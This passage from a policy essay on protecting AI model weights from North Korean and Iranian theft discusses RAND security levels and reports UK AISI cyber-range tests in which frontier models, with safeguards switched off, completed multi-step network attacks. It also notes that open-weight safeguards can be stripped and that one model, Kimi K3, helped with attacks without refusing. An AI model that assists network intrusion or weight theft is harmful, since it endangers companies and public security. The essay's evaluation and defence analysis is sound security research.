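In the same year, Anthropic reported that some of North Korea's remote workers relied on its models even to write basic code. Both cases involve routine work. Such help is useful to a country with many ordinary programmers and few excellent ones, because it can make the ordinary ones faster and help more of them get hired. It doesn't give them the skills of a leading state's specialists, so it doesn't by itself move North Korea into a higher attacker class.

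These cases date from 2025, and AI models have since become much better at hacking. The cases also concern only North Korea, so any benefit to Iran has to be inferred from what the newer models can do.

### The simulated attacks of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated computer networks and measures how far a model can get in attacking them. One of these, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete it, in April 2026. A newer version did better a month later and also finished Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

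| Month (2026) | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | The Last Ones | A newer version completed 6 of 10; OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | The newer version of Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol never did |

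(Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported two successes in ten for GPT-5.5, from an earlier announcement.) The first two networks had no active defenders and the models started with access to them, so AISI could conclude only that the models can attack small, weakly defended companies.

Zero Energy is much harder and more relevant to the theft of weights. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems and no planted way in. The models had to gain administrator control over the research systems. They worked out how the protected services behaved, designed experiments and built their own tools. The typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, even OC3's $1 million budget would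 pay for almost 6,000 runs.

However, the test left out much of what protects a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One Windows protection for stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services more easily than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

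SL4 would add obstacles that Zero Energy didn't include. The test ended as soon as the model recovered one password hash, a short string derived from the password. Under SL4, a model that obtained an administrator's password could read many files, but the hardware limit on outgoing data could make the theft take years, and the model would have to stay hidden throughout. The result makes the network around the weights look much less secure, but it is weaker evidence about SL4's hardware limits.

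### When these tools will reach North Korea and Iran

Neither state can use the models as freely as AISI did, because the companies that run them add safeguards and can close accounts. Models with public weights are easier to obtain, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the leading models with public weights performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

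If a gap of four to seven months held, a public model as capable as April's Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that the gap it measured didn't predict whether public models would repeat that spring's large jumps. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that public models hadn't caught up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, beat earlier public models but was far behind the leading American models at developing exploits. It also helped with attacks without refusing.

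Cost is unlikely to hold either state back. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The two cheaper models are public. Spending more also improves results. The AISI paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found no point at which extra computing stopped helping.

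Whether AI tools can supply what the two states lack depends on the skill. A model good at research and hacking could ease North Korea's shortage of elite developers. Iran has no known zero-days and no close equivalent of North Korea's supply-chain attacks in the cases here, so it might gain even more. But a model can't enter a data centre or tap a cable that runs through another country. It can help a false applicant through a remote interview, but not through a meeting in person. Six attacks improve more than the others between OC4 and OC5, and AI tools probably help least with most of these six.

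AI tools are therefore more likely to improve both states' standard operations than to give either state an OC5 operation. Iran's usual operations could move from upper OC3 into OC4, and ten North Koreans with a good model might do what once took a much larger team. RAND's definitions allow for this because they compare an operation with what the reference team can do. RAND describes its 2024 scores as estimates of what was feasible at the time, so the scores for hacking may already be too low.

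Zero-days could be the exception. RAND's SL4 has four layers of security partly because leading states have large stocks of zero-days. If AI tools let North Korea or Iran find dozens of them, they would gain one of the main advantages of a leading state, and four layers might no longer be enough. Kimi K3's poor results on exploits in AISI's tests suggest that public models were not yet good enough for this at the time. A state that stole the weights of a leading closed model would not be limited to what public models can do, which makes the first successful theft especially dangerous.

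### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same tools on their own systems. AISI used leading models to look for mistakes in its own cloud setup and found several. The results were clearer and more useful when people put more work into guiding the models, so a company with a strong security team should gain more than one that just runs a tool. Anthropic has fixed 18,000 security issues, which suggests that a leading AI company can do this on a large scale.

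AI companies also have their newest models before anyone else does and can use them to look for security flaws. North Korea and Iran may not be able to match those models for months. This short advantage is useful only if the company fixes what it finds. The company has to find and repair every serious flaw, because attackers need only one that works. It may have to wait for a supplier to write a patch, or stop a training run to install it.

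In December 2026, Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 allowed up to seven days for critical updates to production systems. A company could meet that benchmark and still be too slow for an attacker with a good AI model.

The definitions of the security levels have not changed, but the levels are now harder to meet. SL4 must still stop most standard state operations, and those operations can now use tools that did not exist when RAND wrote its list of measures. Before deciding that it needs SL5, a company should check whether its SL4 measures would still stop most of these operations.

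Physical limits hold up better than other security measures as AI advances. A cable of limited capacity carries data no faster for an AI system than for a human hacker, and attackers in Pyongyang or Tehran can't use software alone to reach a network that has no outside connection. Advances in AI therefore strengthen the case for using these SL5 measures, even at a company that doesn't adopt the whole level.

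### The cost of SL5 and the risk that remains at SL4

SL5 would change how an AI company works. Researchers would have to travel to protected rooms, submit code for testing before it could access the weights, and perhaps give up training across several sites. Monitoring would also be difficult. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that techniques used on office networks may not be feasible at the very high data rates of AI computing, and that stopping machines to contain an intruder wastes expensive computing time.

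It would also be hard to sell access to an SL5 model. In 2024, RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers. This is less of a problem for the models Thiergart and colleagues focus on, which would mainly do AI research inside the company. A company that relied on customers for revenue would have to keep a production link open and accept some extra risk, or use its best model only internally.

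These costs are hard to justify for North Korea and Iran alone. Neither has shown the secret expertise of OC5, and SL4 already addresses most of the attacks they are known for. The remaining risk comes mainly from repeated attempts, placed or recruited insiders, and AI tools that may uncover many new flaws. A company can reduce each of these without adopting all of SL5, for example with a stricter limit on outgoing data, an isolated network for its most dangerous models, and more independent layers of defense.

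China and Russia provide a stronger case for SL5. If a leading state would make stealing a model a top priority, the company needs SL5 to protect it. The exact tier of North Korea and Iran then hardly matters, because a defence that could stop the strongest states' best operations should stop theirs too. This argument is most convincing for a model that can automate AI research. It is weaker for one that mainly helps with weapons the strongest states could already build, since they have less reason to spend $1 billion on stealing it.

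SL4 is still worth having, although it can't keep China out. SL5 is at least two years away even on the task force's schedule, and in the meantime a company with SL4 can stop most other thieves. That would leave fewer stolen copies that someone could sell, lose or misuse.

One possible compromise is to protect only some models at the higher level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, proposes "differential security", in which companies apply a stricter standard to internal models that are riskier than their best public one. Only the people who work on those models would face the disruption. This approach would also suit SL5's isolated network, which is easiest to use for a model that has no customers. But companies often discover what a model can do only after training it, so they would have to build the secure facility before knowing which model needed it.

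Companies may also need governments to share the cost. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important step. The resulting agenda also calls for public money for security measures that a company can't justify commercially. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of the writers work for or own companies that would profit from such spending, but the economic argument for sharing the cost doesn't depend on them.

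Deterrence would probably work better against China than against North Korea or Iran. China has a lot of trade to lose, while North Korea is already under heavy sanctions and Iran is at war with the United States. The threat of further punishment gives these two states less reason to hold back, so a company has to rely more on its own defences against them than against China, which is more capable but more cautious.
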